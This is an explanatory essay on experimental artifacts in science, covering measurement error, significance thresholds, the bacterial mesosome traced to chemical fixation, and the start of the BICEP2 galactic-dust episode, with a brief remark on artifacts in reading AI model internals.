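# Instrument artifacts mistaken for discoveries, from bacterial mesosomes to the insides of AI models

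## What is an experimental artifact?

An experimental artifact (also spelled "artefact") is a feature of a scientific result that comes from preparing, measuring or analysing an object rather than from the object. Crease (2022), in *Avoiding artefacts*, gives two everyday examples: a blotch on a microscope slide that looks like a cell, and light reflected off a telescope's support that looks like a new astronomical object. Researchers learn to recognise the common artifacts in their field, but a few uncommon ones have been mistaken for discoveries. From about 1960 until the early 1980s, many microbiologists believed in the mesosome, a structure inside bacteria that the researchers' own chemicals had produced. In 2011, physicists running OPERA, a neutrino detector in Italy, reported particles travelling faster than light, and later found a faulty fibre-optic connection. In 2014, the team behind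 BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had detected a trace of gravitational waves from the early universe, but dust in our own galaxy could explain the signal. Researchers who study AI models by examining the numbers inside them have begun to find similar errors in their own methods.

### The measurement chain

A measurement chain connects an object to a claim about it. Somebody prepares the object, an instrument turns some property of it into readings, an analysis turns the readings into a number or a picture, and somebody interprets the result to make a claim.

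Suppose a chemist suspects that a liquid produces its own heat. The chemist keeps a flask of it in a bath at 5 °C, draws off 10 grams, dips in a thermometer from a bench at 25 °C, and reads 6.8 °C. Repeated measurements on fresh samples give about the same result. The chemist averages the readings, subtracts the bath temperature, and concludes that the liquid is 1.8 °C warmer than the bath.

Suppose a chemist puts a thermometer at 25 °C into 10 grams of liquid at 5 °C. If the liquid holds heat about as well as water does, and the thermometer holds as much heat as one gram of water, the two settle at (10 × 5 + 1 × 25) / 11 ≈ 6.8 °C. The thermometer is accurate, since the sample really is at 6.8 °C by the time the chemist looks, so checking it against a better thermometer would reveal no fault. The error arose because the thermometer warmed the sample.

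A null test would expose the artifact. In a null test, researchers run the method on something they know lacks the effect, so the method should find nothing. Plain water from the same bath has no source of heat, yet the thermometer would still read 6.8 °C. Biologists call this a negative control, and *Conceptualizing experimental controls using the potential outcomes framework* (2021) describes controls as a way to detect flaws in a design and assess measurement error. The chemist could also change the conditions by using a kilogram of liquid instead of 10 grams. The reading would then drop to 5.02 °C, which points to the thermometer as the cause.

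### Craver and Dan-Cohen's definition

The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen became interested in artifacts while observing a synthetic biology laboratory at Princeton, where two researchers spent months trying to convince reviewers that their main result counted as a result. She looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science, found none, and wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver. Colaço (2024) quotes their definition in *When remediating one artifact results in another*. In plainer words, an artifact is a systematic deviation in the data that has a cause other than the thing under study, and that breaks or weakens the link by which the data indicate that thing. In the chemist's case, the cause is the heat of the thermometer, and a reading of 6.8 °C no longer indicates that the liquid was at 6.8 °C in its flask.

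Under the second, pragmatic half of the definition, what counts as an artifact depends on what the researcher wants to learn. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where Craver and Dan-Cohen work, illustrates this with sonograms, in which kidney stones make the image sparkle. To an anatomist the sparkles are artifacts because nothing in a kidney sparkles, but a doctor can use them as evidence that something is scattering the sound waves in a distinctive way.

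The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) points out that all data, not just artifacts, come out of a procedure. Artifacts differ from good data in misrepresenting the object. The chemist's reading could serve as good data for someone who knew about the thermometer's effect. Colaço distinguishes three remedies, all of which apply here. The chemist can prevent the artifact by cooling the thermometer to 5 °C beforehand, reduce it by using a larger sample, or correct for it by calculating the original temperature from the reading R as 1.1R − 2.5.

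Correcting for an artifact is risky because the correction can miss part of the problem or bring out another artifact. Colaço's main case is a kind of brain scanning in which researchers measure how strongly the activity of different areas is correlated while a person rests. They had reported that short-range connections weaken and long-range ones strengthen as children grow up. They later found that head movement during a scan raises many short-range correlations and lowers many long-range ones, and the pattern usually disappeared once they took movement into account. "My favorite result of the last five years is an artifact," one of them said. They had already known about head movement and had been realigning the images to correct for it, but this did not remove the disturbance that movement causes in the magnetic signal. Their newer corrections then brought out a different artifact, caused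 by the subjects' breathing.

### Artifacts and wrong theories

An experiment can also go wrong because the idea behind it is poor. In *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, Feest (2022) distinguishes such flaws from artifacts, using an old dispute about perception as an example. One school of psychologists held that perception consists of simple sensations, each tied to a simple stimulus, and its members produced such sensations in the laboratory. Their opponents, the Gestalt psychologists, did not dispute that this could be done, but they doubted that it shed light on ordinary perception, in which people hardly ever meet a simple stimulus on its own. The data were not contaminated, so a better instrument would not have settled the dispute.

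Feest does call such conclusions "higher-order artifacts", but the difference affects where a researcher should look for the error. Someone who suspects an artifact should look for a cause somewhere in the chain, but if the problem is the theory, there may be nothing wrong with the chain.

### Chance, systematic error and five sigma

Chance results are easier to separate from artifacts, at least in principle, because they disappear with more data. ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, both recorded an excess of photon pairs at around 750 GeV, which could have meant a new particle. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the strength of the two signals as 3.9 and 3.4 sigma. Both vanished when the teams took more data.

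Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely random results scatter. Physicists use it to express how far a result lies from what they would expect without any new effect. Each number of sigmas corresponds to a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no new effect. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma, a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. The p-value is not the probability that the effect is unreal. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) uses an example to warn against confusing the two: very few people who eat toast for breakfast are murderers, even if perhaps half of all murderers eat it.

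The five-sigma convention grew out of experience with false alarms. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace it to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. He estimated that the field's graphs produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, any of which might look like a new particle. A chance fluctuation exceeds four sigma about once in 32,000 tries, so several bumps that large should appear by chance every year. At five sigma, the rate falls to about one every 35 years.

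Five sigma protects against random error, but not against systematic error, which shifts every measurement the same way. Each reading is the true value plus a fixed bias *b* and a random error of typical size σ. Averaging *N* readings shrinks the random part to about σ/√*N* but leaves *b* unchanged. The apparent significance of the bias is therefore *b*√*N*/σ, which grows with *N*, so a chemist who answers doubts by collecting more data in the same way becomes more certain of a false result. If the chemist's readings scatter by half a degree, a single one lies 3.6 sigma above the temperature of the bath. The average of 25 readings lies 18 sigma above it, and the average of 100 lies 36 sigma above it.

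Physicists usually quote two uncertainties with a result, one statistical and one systematic. Junk and Lyons define error as the unknown difference between an estimate and the true value, and uncertainty as the researchers' estimate of how large that difference might be. The systematic uncertainty is only as reliable as the researchers' list of possible errors. Junk and Lyons acknowledge that an error missing from this list can produce a false discovery at any level of statistical significance. They still see a benefit in a high significance threshold, because it practically excludes chance and lets the discussion concentrate on systematic effects.

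Even an error on the list can make a result look far more significant than it is if researchers underestimate it. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, considers a result whose uncertainty is mainly systematic. If the true uncertainty is twice the quoted one, five sigma becomes 2.5, and the p-value rises by a factor of about 20,000. Lyons suggests different thresholds for different claims, from three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts to more than eight for neutrinos faster than light. But no threshold protects against a bias that nobody has thought of, since a result produced by such a bias will pass any threshold given enough data. Lyons credits the physicist Bob Cousins with a suggestion that seems more useful to me, which is to calculate how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, and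 then ask whether an error of that size is plausible.

Distrusting surprising results can also lead scientists to dismiss real effects. In 1961 a group led by Robert Adair at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York saw particles called long-lived kaons decay in a way that the accepted theory forbade. The group rebuilt its equipment piece by piece and still saw the decays. Some historians have called the result an artifact. Crease partly disagrees, because a cleaner, Nobel Prize-winning experiment by James Cronin and Val Fitch soon showed that such decays do occur, and some of what Adair's group saw was probably the same effect.

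### Four ways to go wrong

Preparing a sample can create the structure that researchers then observe. In the standard example, the mesosome, chemical treatment of the bacteria produced what microscopists saw. The instrument may still have worked perfectly, as the chemist's thermometer did.

A fault in the equipment can shift a reading, as OPERA's fibre-optic connection did. At school, Crease measured the force between two charged spheres and repeatedly got results that disagreed with Coulomb's law, until the teacher noticed that the power supply was faulty. Crease had suspected a mistake from the start, because the textbook and the rest of the class had the right answer. Researchers working on an open question have no such answer to check their results against.

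Researchers can mistake a foreground, which is a real signal from another source, for the signal they are looking for. An example is the glow of Galactic dust in front of the far older light that BICEP2's team wanted to study. In such cases the instrument can be working properly and the reading correct, and a second instrument pointed at the same patch of sky would pick up the same thing.

The analysis can also produce the pattern. Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate in physics, described a program called GAME, written by a colleague, that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve with no particle in it. Grosso and colleagues relate that in its first use, the experimenter picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one. Each bump in the simulated graphs arose by chance, but a person hunting for bumps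 could be expected to find some, so a method can reliably turn random noise into findings. In a graph of pure noise with 100 independent bins, the chance that at least one bin reaches a p-value below 1% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and they address it with a large-scale null test. They simulate data without any new particle, run the entire analysis on them and count how often it produces a result as striking as the real one. One such search, by the CDF collaboration in the United States, scanned 5,036 distributions. The method takes a lot of computation when the analysis uses machine learning, because each simulated data set may require training the model again. The test is also more necessary in that case, since a flexible model can fit chance fluctuations anywhere in the data.

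In the narrow sense, an artifact comes from the procedure, so structures made by preparation, readings shifted by a fault and patterns introduced by analysis all qualify. A foreground such as the dust in BICEP2's data does not, because the dust exists and BICEP2 did measure its glow. Craver and Dan-Cohen's wider definition counts BICEP2's signal as an artifact, because dust is a cause of the data other than the one under study.

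### Reading a model's internals

Training a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, fixes a set of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. When the network processes an input, it combines that input with the weights in a long series of calculations, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. "Reading a model's internals" means drawing conclusions from these numbers about what the model has computed or represented. Researchers can copy the activations exactly from a computer's memory, as often as they like, without disturbing them, which is a large advantage over a microbiologist with an electron microscope. But the activations for a single word may be a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. To claim that some pattern among them stands for the French language, or for an intention to deceive, a researcher has to choose inputs, sometimes alter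 the model, run a further analysis on the numbers and interpret the results, and an artifact can enter at any of those steps.

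## How did preparing bacteria for the electron microscope create a false organelle?

A conventional electron microscope cannot show the inside of a living bacterium. Its beam travels through a vacuum, where the cell's water would boil away, and penetrates so poorly that a specimen should be no more than about 0.08 micrometres thick, less than a tenth of the width of many bacteria. Cells also consist mainly of light elements, which give a faint image. From the 1950s on, microbiologists worked around these problems by treating bacteria with chemicals, replacing their water with plastic, slicing them and staining the slices with heavy metals. In many of the resulting pictures, they saw a bag of folded membrane extending inward from the cell membrane, the thin layer of fat and protein that encloses the cell's contents. They called the bag a mesosome and took it for an organelle, a part of the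 cell with its own function. Later work showed that the folds form while the chemicals are acting on the cell.

### From living cell to thin section

The first step is fixation, which is meant to keep every part of the cell where it was in life. *Lessons from Literature of Prominent Pioneers in the Early Days* (Kondo and Hipkaeo, 2025) describes the two main chemicals. Osmium tetroxide fixes lipids, the fatty molecules that make up much of a membrane. It also darkens them in the image, because osmium is a heavy element. Glutaraldehyde, which came into use in 1963, links proteins to one another, and microscopists usually follow it with osmium.

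The standard recipe for fixing bacteria came from Antoinette Ryter, Eduard Kellenberger and a colleague in 1958. Microbiologists using it typically added osmium tetroxide to the growth medium at a concentration of 0.1%, waited half an hour or more, and then left the cells overnight in a 1% solution. The fixative makes the cell membrane leaky, as Woldringh (2023) points out in *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, so substances that the membrane normally keeps apart can mix. Some enzymes also keep working during fixation. In 1974, Higgins and Daneo-Moore reported in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* signs that the bacterium *Streptococcus faecalis* partly digests its own wall during osmium fixation, though not during glutaraldehyde fixation. But cells that had built radioactive glycerol into their lipids lost some of it after glutaraldehyde treatment.

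The next chemical is uranyl acetate, a uranium salt that binds to DNA and to the phosphate groups in membranes. It mainly makes membranes easier to see. Because it is added after the osmium, it outlines whatever shape the membrane has by then, and an artificial fold looks as sharp as a natural one.

The microscopist then replaces the cell's water with alcohol or acetone. These solvents can wash out lipids, and the loss of water can shrink the cell. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021) reports that endosomes (small membrane bags that sort incoming material) in human cells were round after rapid freezing but irregular after chemical fixation, with broad tubes sticking out. The chemically fixed endosomes had lost volume but kept the same length of membrane. Their shape changed because a smaller bag needs less membrane. If a closed bag loses 30% of its volume and keeps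 its shape, it needs only 0.7^(2/3), or about 79%, of its original surface, so the remaining 21% has to fold or bulge.

Liquid resin then soaks into the cell and hardens into a block. The resin protects the specimen from the vacuum, the beam and the knife, which could tear it apart, but it can also damage the cell as it sets. Finally, a glass or diamond knife cuts the block into slices and can compress or scratch them. Each slice is so thin that a tube, a sphere and a deep pocket in the membrane can all appear as a ring.

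### Naming the mesosome

George Chapman and James Hillier saw the structures in 1953, in some of the first thin sections of *Bacillus cereus*. They could not make out any membranes, and called the structures "peripheral bodies". The bodies lay close to the new wall that grows across a dividing cell, so Chapman and Hillier guessed that they helped build it. By 1960, Philip Fitz-James had sharper pictures, and he introduced the name "mesosome", or middle body, for a membranous structure in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium*. A year later, Woutera van Iterson called them "chondrioids" because she thought they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the organelles that supply animal and plant cells with energy.

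The most influential proposal was that mesosomes help separate the copies of a cell's DNA. Bacteria have no visible machinery like the spindle that pulls chromosomes apart in animal cells, so biologists wondered how each daughter cell gets its copy. In 1963 François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin suggested that the DNA is anchored to the membrane, and that new membrane growing between two anchor points carries the copies apart. Mesosomes seemed to be the anchors, because in sections of *Bacillus subtilis* they often touched the nucleoid, the region that holds the DNA. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that Ryter cut whole cells into series of slices and proposed that the mesosome divides in two, each half taking a nucleoid with it. *Escherichia coli* lacked mesosomes of this kind, so its DNA would have to attach directly to the membrane.

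By the early 1970s the proposed functions also included secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and the formation of spores. Higgins and Daneo-Moore noted that researchers had assigned most of these functions from the location and number of mesosomes in cells doing a particular job. Biochemical evidence was scarce because nobody could purify mesosomes reliably. That required an enzyme or other substance that occurred only in mesosomes, and biochemists had not found one. Mesosomes could still have been organelles made of ordinary cell membrane, but biochemists could not have distinguished such organelles from cell membrane that had folded up.

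### Nanninga's experiment

Nanne Nanninga, a young researcher in van Iterson's laboratory, began studying *B. subtilis* around 1967 with freeze-fracture, a method that Hans Moor and colleagues in Zürich had invented a few years earlier. The microscopist freezes the cells, cracks the frozen block open in a vacuum, and evaporates a metal such as platinum onto the broken surface at an angle, so that anything sticking out leaves a shadow in the metal. The microscopist then cleans off the remains of the cells and looks at the metal cast. Yeast frozen this way could grow again after thawing, so the casts apparently showed cells as they had been when alive.

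The casts were hard to interpret. Moor thought the crack ran along the outside of a membrane, but Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it splits the membrane between its two layers of lipid. Nanninga tested this by making casts of both halves of the same broken bacterium. To find the first matching halves, he printed photographs of the two casts at about ten square metres each, laid them on the library floor and walked over them with a pointing stick. His results supported Branton.

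For his 1971 paper, Nanninga compared two sets of *B. subtilis* cells. He froze and fractured one set directly, and fixed the other with osmium tetroxide before freezing and fracturing it. He saw very few mesosomes in the unfixed cells and many in the fixed ones.

This comparison greatly narrowed the possible sources of an artifact. He had not treated the fixed cells with alcohol, embedded them in resin or sliced them before fracturing them, yet they had mesosomes. The mesosomes therefore did not depend on those steps, and the important difference was the osmium.

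Nanninga offered two interpretations. Mesosomes might exist in living cells but show up in a fracture only after a fixative stabilises them. Or young cells might have no mesosomes, and the fixative might cause the membrane to form them. Both interpretations predict few mesosomes without osmium and many with it, so more careful counts could not have shown which was right.

He also had a good reason not to treat the absence of mesosomes from an image as proof that cells lacked them. The nucleoid, the region that holds a bacterium's DNA, was often hard to see in freeze-fractured *E. coli*, probably because of ice crystals. If freeze-fracture could miss a structure known to exist, it might also miss a delicate membrane sac.

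The paper ended with the caution that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes from chemically fixed cells. Nanninga has since written that this sentence softened his real opinion, that mesosomes might well be artifacts, and that a diagram in the paper left no doubt about his view. When he presented his results at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Members of his own laboratory argued about mesosomes too. Woldringh, then a doctoral student there, remembers "emotional and unsolvable discussions about mesosomes".

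### The case for a real mesosome

Nanninga's study had been qualitative, but Michael Higgins and Lolita Daneo-Moore at Temple University in Philadelphia used systematic counts to defend the first interpretation. They examined only *S. faecalis* cells that had broken lengthwise through the middle, with 50 or more for most treatments. Their main results were as follows.

| Treatment before freezing | Fractured cells with visible mesosomes |
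|---|---|
| None, cells at 37 °C | 2% |
| 20% glycerol, cells at 37 °C | 27% |
| Chilled over ice | 6% |
| Chilled over ice, then 20% glycerol | 50% |
| 2% glutaraldehyde for one hour | 72% |
| 0.1% osmium tetroxide for half an hour | 65% |

On average, they saw mesosomes about 92% less often in unfixed cells than in fixed ones, which confirmed Nanninga's finding. They then tested whether a fixative might create mesosomes by stopping some of the cell's chemistry sooner than the rest, so that the cell kept making membrane for a while after other production had stopped. They fed the cells radioactive ingredients of DNA, RNA, protein and lipid and found that both fixatives quickly halted production of all four, so the cells were not growing mesosomes after the fixative was added.

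They concluded that mesosomes were real and that the fracture usually hid them. Freeze-fracture shows a membrane well when the crack runs along its surface, leaving a smooth bump or hollow. A crack straight across the membrane leaves only a thin edge, which is easy to lose in the grainy background. On their account, mesosomes in unfixed cells mostly break across, and both fixatives and glycerol make them break along the surface or otherwise become easier to see. They considered the glycerol result especially important because glycerol is not a fixative, yet it revealed mesosomes in the same places as the fixatives did.

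Their data do not support this account as well as they hoped. If glycerol and glutaraldehyde make membranes split along the surface, they might do the same to the cell membrane. Higgins and Daneo-Moore compared the two kinds of break there and found no change. They replied that mesosomes might differ chemically from the rest of the membrane. Glycerol may also alter the membrane itself. A 20% solution draws water out of a cell, at least until the glycerol gets in, and a cell that suddenly loses water has more membrane than it needs.

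The 65% figure for osmium is also less reliable than it looks. Osmium-fixed cells rarely broke cleanly, and in most experiments only 8 to 14% of them showed mesosomes. The 65% comes from the best fractures, which had a fine-grained interior. Higgins and Daneo-Moore left out smeared fractures because a mesosome would be hard to see in them, and the result agreed with the 68% they found in thin sections. But smeared fractures rarely showed mesosomes, as they knew, so leaving them out raised the figure. The glutaraldehyde figure does not have this problem.

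They also argued that mesosomes must be real because their size followed the cell's physiology. In experiments they had published two years earlier, mesosomes shrank when a drug stopped the cells from copying their DNA. When the antibiotic chloramphenicol stopped the cells from making protein, the average area of mesosome in a section grew by about 85%. But an artifact can follow the cell's physiology too. A drug may change how much membrane a cell has, or how firmly the wall and the cell's contents support it, and so change what the fixative does to the membrane.

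### Freezing the whole cell

The shape of mesosomes also depended on the fixative. Higgins and Daneo-Moore saw a bag of tubes and bubbles on a stalk after using glutaraldehyde, but a tight package of onion-like layers after using osmium alone. Manuel Silva and colleagues investigated this variability in 1976, in what Nanninga describes as extensive electron-microscopic and biochemical experiments on chemically fixed cells. Because the shape varied with the fixative, nobody could tell from such pictures what a mesosome looks like in a living cell. The variation does not prove that mesosomes are artifacts, since fixation can also distort a real organelle.

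To choose between Nanninga's interpretations, researchers needed a method that would show a mesosome however it was cut, without giving one time to form. Freeze-substitution meets both requirements. The microscopist freezes the cells too fast for their parts to rearrange, then replaces the ice with a solvent kept far below zero. A fixative in the solvent acts on the cells while they are still extremely cold. The microscopist then embeds the cells in resin, slices them and stains them as usual.

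*Ultrastructure of macromolecular assemblies contributing to bacterial spore resistance* (2024) describes a modern method of preparing *B. subtilis*. The researchers froze the cells at −196 °C under about 2,000 times atmospheric pressure, which hinders ice crystal growth. They kept the cells at −90 °C for 80 hours in acetone containing 2% osmium tetroxide, then warmed them to 0 °C, at two degrees an hour for most of the way. The osmium is twenty times as concentrated as in the first stage of the old method and acts for far longer, but the cold has already immobilized the membranes.

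In 1981 Ebersold and colleagues prepared bacteria by rapid freezing and freeze-substitution and found no mesosomes. This result answers the main objection of Higgins and Daneo-Moore, because a membrane cut straight across appears as a sharp dark line in a stained section. A mesosome therefore could not have gone unseen in the way they had suggested.

Freeze-substitution still uses osmium, acetone and resin, which could themselves create artifacts. Researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg avoided all three by vitrification, cooling water so quickly that it becomes solid without forming crystals. According to Europhysics News (1987), this is quick and easy for a thin film of liquid, but a bulkier sample has to be cut into slices below −150 °C. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Jacques Dubochet, who later shared a Nobel Prize for developing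 this kind of microscopy, and his colleagues described such slices of several species, including *B. subtilis*. The slices were unstained and contained the cells' own water.

The method had its own faults. Dubochet's group added glucose to protect the cells from freezing damage, and the knife badly damaged the frozen slices, though they could recognise the knife damage because it always lined up with the direction of cutting. They could see details of the cell's outer layers down to about 3 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), including the 5.5-nanometre-thick membrane of *Staphylococcus aureus*, so a large bag of folded membrane should have been visible. They concluded that mesosomes are artifacts that appear in large numbers during osmium fixation. The nucleoid, by contrast, was visible in growing cells as a vague central region even without fixation, and became clearer when they fixed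 or stained the cells.

Nanninga's second interpretation was therefore right in substance, though philosophers of science still disagree about which evidence should have settled the matter.

### How a membrane can fold during fixation

The usual explanation is that osmium acts slowly enough for the cell's membrane to fold before it hardens. The first osmium treatment lasted half an hour or more, about as long as *S. faecalis* took to grow and divide in the Philadelphia experiments, whereas researchers can freeze a thin sample within milliseconds. During the osmium treatment, the membrane becomes leaky and the balance of water and salts across it changes. If the cell's contents shrink or pull away from the wall, some of the membrane becomes surplus and can fold inwards. The osmium then hardens the fold, and the later steps preserve and stain it.

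A membrane can fold without growing. Its lipids form a fluid sheet in which molecules slide past one another, a model that Jonathan Singer and Garth Nicolson proposed in 1972 and biologists soon adopted. Glutaraldehyde mainly links proteins together, so lipids can keep moving after a cell has stopped making anything. Higgins and Daneo-Moore's experiment with radioactive ingredients therefore did not show that mesosomes exist in living cells. It showed that fixed cells do not make new membrane, but folding needs only the membrane a cell already has.

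The same explanation accounts for the effect of glycerol. It also explains why thin sections and freeze-fractures of glutaraldehyde-fixed cells agree, since the folds would have formed before the two procedures diverged. It is less clear what causes most of the folding. Loss of water, damage to the wall and changes in the lipids could all contribute, perhaps to different degrees in different species.

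### Folds in damaged cells

Mesosomes still appear in the scientific literature. Microbiologists testing new antibiotics often see very similar folds in treated bacteria, and many use them as evidence of how a drug works. At first, this seems to conflict with the idea that fixation creates mesosomes, because the untreated bacteria are fixed too.

*Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* (2022) describes *B. subtilis* grown for 12 hours with or without diaphorin, a toxic substance made by bacteria that live inside an insect. Treated cells had rough, damaged surfaces and often contained mesosome-like structures, which filled some of these cells completely. The structures were not conspicuous in untreated cells. The researchers accept that fixatives produce mesosomes, but they point out that the structures appear preferentially in bacteria exposed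 to antibacterial agents, and take this as a sign that the agents have altered the membrane.

Other studies have reported the same contrast in *S. aureus*, a common cause of infections. *Antibacterial and immunomodulatory activities of insect defensins-DLP2 and DLP4 against multidrug-resistant Staphylococcus* (2017) describes a drug-resistant strain treated for two hours with defensins, small proteins that insects use against microbes. Clusters of mesosome-like structures appeared in treated cells but not in untreated ones. *Ramoplanin at Bactericidal Concentrations Induces Bacterial Membrane Depolarization in Staphylococcus aureus* (2014) compares ramoplanin with another antibiotic, vancomycin, which disrupts cell wall construction. Both drugs roughened the wall, but only ramoplanin produced mesosomes.

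These comparisons make it unlikely that fixation alone produced the structures, because it should then have produced them in the controls too. They also show that chemical preparation does not give every healthy bacterium obvious mesosomes. The contrast could arise because the drug folds the membrane while the cell is alive, or because it weakens the membrane so that it folds when the fixative arrives. In the second case the folds are an artifact, but they still provide information about the drug, just as the sparkles on a sonogram can help a doctor find a kidney stone.

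| | Healthy cells | Drug-treated cells |
|---|---|---|
| Chemically fixed | Few or no folds in the studies above | Many folds |
| Frozen without a fixative | No folds expected | Folds only if the drug makes them by itself |

Comparing fixed cells fills only the top row of this table. The result in the bottom right-hand corner would decide the question. Higgins and Daneo-Moore came close to getting that result in 1974, when they froze cells that had spent 15 minutes in chloramphenicol and saw mesosomes in 15% of them. That is more than the 2% in cells at body temperature, but the figure for their other unfixed cells ranged up to 20%, so the difference does not show much.

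Researchers interpret the folds differently. The defensin researchers suggest that they are a bacterial defence. *Antimicrobial Activity of an Fmoc-Plantaricin 149 Derivative Peptide against Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria* (2023) describes them as a response to membrane or wall damage. *Mechanism of action of sprG1-encoded type I toxins in Staphylococcus aureus* (2023) examines toxins that the bacterium itself produces. In that study the structures often lay at the septum, the partition that forms between daughter cells, which the researchers took to suggest that the toxins block division. The damage interpretation seems the safest, since it holds whether the folds formed before or during fixation. Calling the folds a defence would require evidence that living cells make them and that cells with more of them survive better.

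### Internal membranes in frozen cells

A few researchers still regard mesosomes as normal parts of a bacterium. Li, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria*, describe them as unique membranous structures that should take part in several fundamental processes. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why mesosomes are absent when researchers freeze healthy cells fast enough.

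Bacteria can have internal membranes. Some photosynthetic species fold their membranes inwards to make room for the machinery that captures light. *Subcompartmentalization by cross-membranes during early growth of Streptomyces hyphae* (2016) showed that the thread-like bacterium *Streptomyces* divides its young filaments with membranes that have no detectable wall material in them. These membranes were visible in cells frozen within milliseconds, without a fixative. This helps the case against the mesosome because it shows that rapid freezing can preserve internal membranes.

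*Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (Afonso, Botting and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that mesosomes are artifacts. Afonso and colleagues froze whole cells of a bacterium from drinking water in liquid ethane, photographed each cell from many angles and combined the images by computer into a three-dimensional picture. In about 35% of the cells, the inner membrane folded deep into the interior, usually near the ends of the cell. The folds were curved and connected to one another, and appeared in both strains they examined. They call the folds mesosome-like and suggest that the extra surface might help the cell take up iron.

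These cells were never exposed to a fixative, so the old explanation does not apply. But the result does not show that the classic mesosomes were real. Those were reported mostly in Gram-positive bacteria, which have one membrane and usually a thick wall, while *D. acidovorans* is Gram-negative, with a thin wall and a second membrane outside it. *B. subtilis* and *S. aureus*, two of the species in which Dubochet's group had looked for mesosomes without a fixative, are both Gram-positive.

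The folds in *D. acidovorans* could still come from a step before freezing. Afonso and colleagues grew the bacteria overnight on a jelly and then moved them into a salt solution, which might have changed the balance of water across their membranes. They considered whether the folds were artifacts and checked that they appeared in three separate cultures of each strain. An accident in one culture is therefore unlikely to explain the folds, but every culture was moved into the salt solution. Growing some of the cells in liquid and freezing them in that same liquid would be a better test.

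## How did dust in our galaxy pass for gravitational waves from the early universe?

In March 2014, the BICEP2 team announced a faint swirl in the polarisation of microwaves from the sky, which they took for the imprint of gravitational waves from the first instant of the universe. Less than a year later, a joint analysis with the team behind Planck, a European satellite, showed that much of the signal came from dust in our galaxy, and that the rest was too weak to count as evidence of gravitational waves. Unlike the mesosome, the pattern existed before anyone measured it. It is an artifact only in Craver and Dan-Cohen's wide sense, because the telescope worked properly and the team misinterpreted what it detected.

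### Polarisation of the oldest light

The cosmic microwave background (CMB) is the oldest light that telescopes can detect. For roughly its first 380,000 years, the universe was filled with a hot gas of electrons and atomic nuclei that scattered light. When the gas cooled enough for atoms to form, light could travel freely. That light now reaches Earth from every direction as microwaves with a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero).

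Light is polarised if its waves vibrate more strongly along one line than across it. An electron polarises the light it scatters when, for example, more light reaches it from left and right than from above and below. Many electrons were lit unevenly like this as the fog cleared, so the CMB is slightly polarised. At each point in the sky, astronomers can draw a short line showing the direction and strength of the polarisation.

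Cosmologists divide the pattern of these lines into E-modes and B-modes. In an E-mode, the lines around a spot point towards it or circle it, and the pattern looks the same in a mirror. In a B-mode, the lines slant at 45 degrees like the blades of a pinwheel, and a mirror turns a left-handed swirl into a right-handed one. Differences in the density of matter have no handedness, so they gave the early light only E-modes. Gravitational waves, which stretch space in one direction while squeezing it in another, can produce both E-modes and B-modes.

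Many cosmologists think such waves came from inflation, a hypothetical burst of nearly exponential expansion that lasted a tiny fraction of a second. Inflation would explain why distant parts of the universe look so alike, and it would also have stretched quantum fluctuations in gravity into waves of every length. A wave starts to oscillate only once light has had time to cross it, and the expansion of the universe weakens it from then on. By the time the fog cleared, the short waves had mostly faded, while the longest had hardly begun to change. The waves that were just starting to oscillate at that time left the strongest B-modes, in patches about two degrees across on today's sky, four times the width of the full Moon.

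Cosmologists label angular sizes by the multipole, ℓ, which is roughly 180 degrees divided by the angular size. The signal from inflation should peak near ℓ = 80, or about two degrees. Gravity from galaxies and other matter also makes B-modes, by bending the CMB's light on its way here and turning some of the E-modes into B-modes. This effect, called lensing, peaks at much smaller sizes, near ℓ = 1,000, so an observer looking at degree scales has a chance of seeing the signal from gravitational waves.

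The tensor-to-scalar ratio, *r*, compares the strength of gravitational waves (tensor fluctuations) with that of density differences (scalar fluctuations) in the early universe. It depends on the energy at which inflation took place. The B-mode power, the average square of the pattern's strength, is proportional to *r*. At ℓ = 80 it is 6.71 × 10⁻² µK² for *r* = 1 (a µK is a millionth of a kelvin). For *r* = 0.2 it is therefore 1.34 × 10⁻² µK², which corresponds to differences of about 0.12 µK in a background of 2.7 K.

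### The 2014 announcement

The BICEP2 telescope had an aperture of only 26 centimetres, enough to resolve patterns two degrees wide. Its 512 detectors all observed in one frequency band around 150 GHz. From 2010 to 2012 it collected about 590 days of data on a patch of 380 square degrees, about 1% of the sky. The team had chosen this patch because maps of the total glow of dust, which don't show polarisation, showed exceptionally little dust there.

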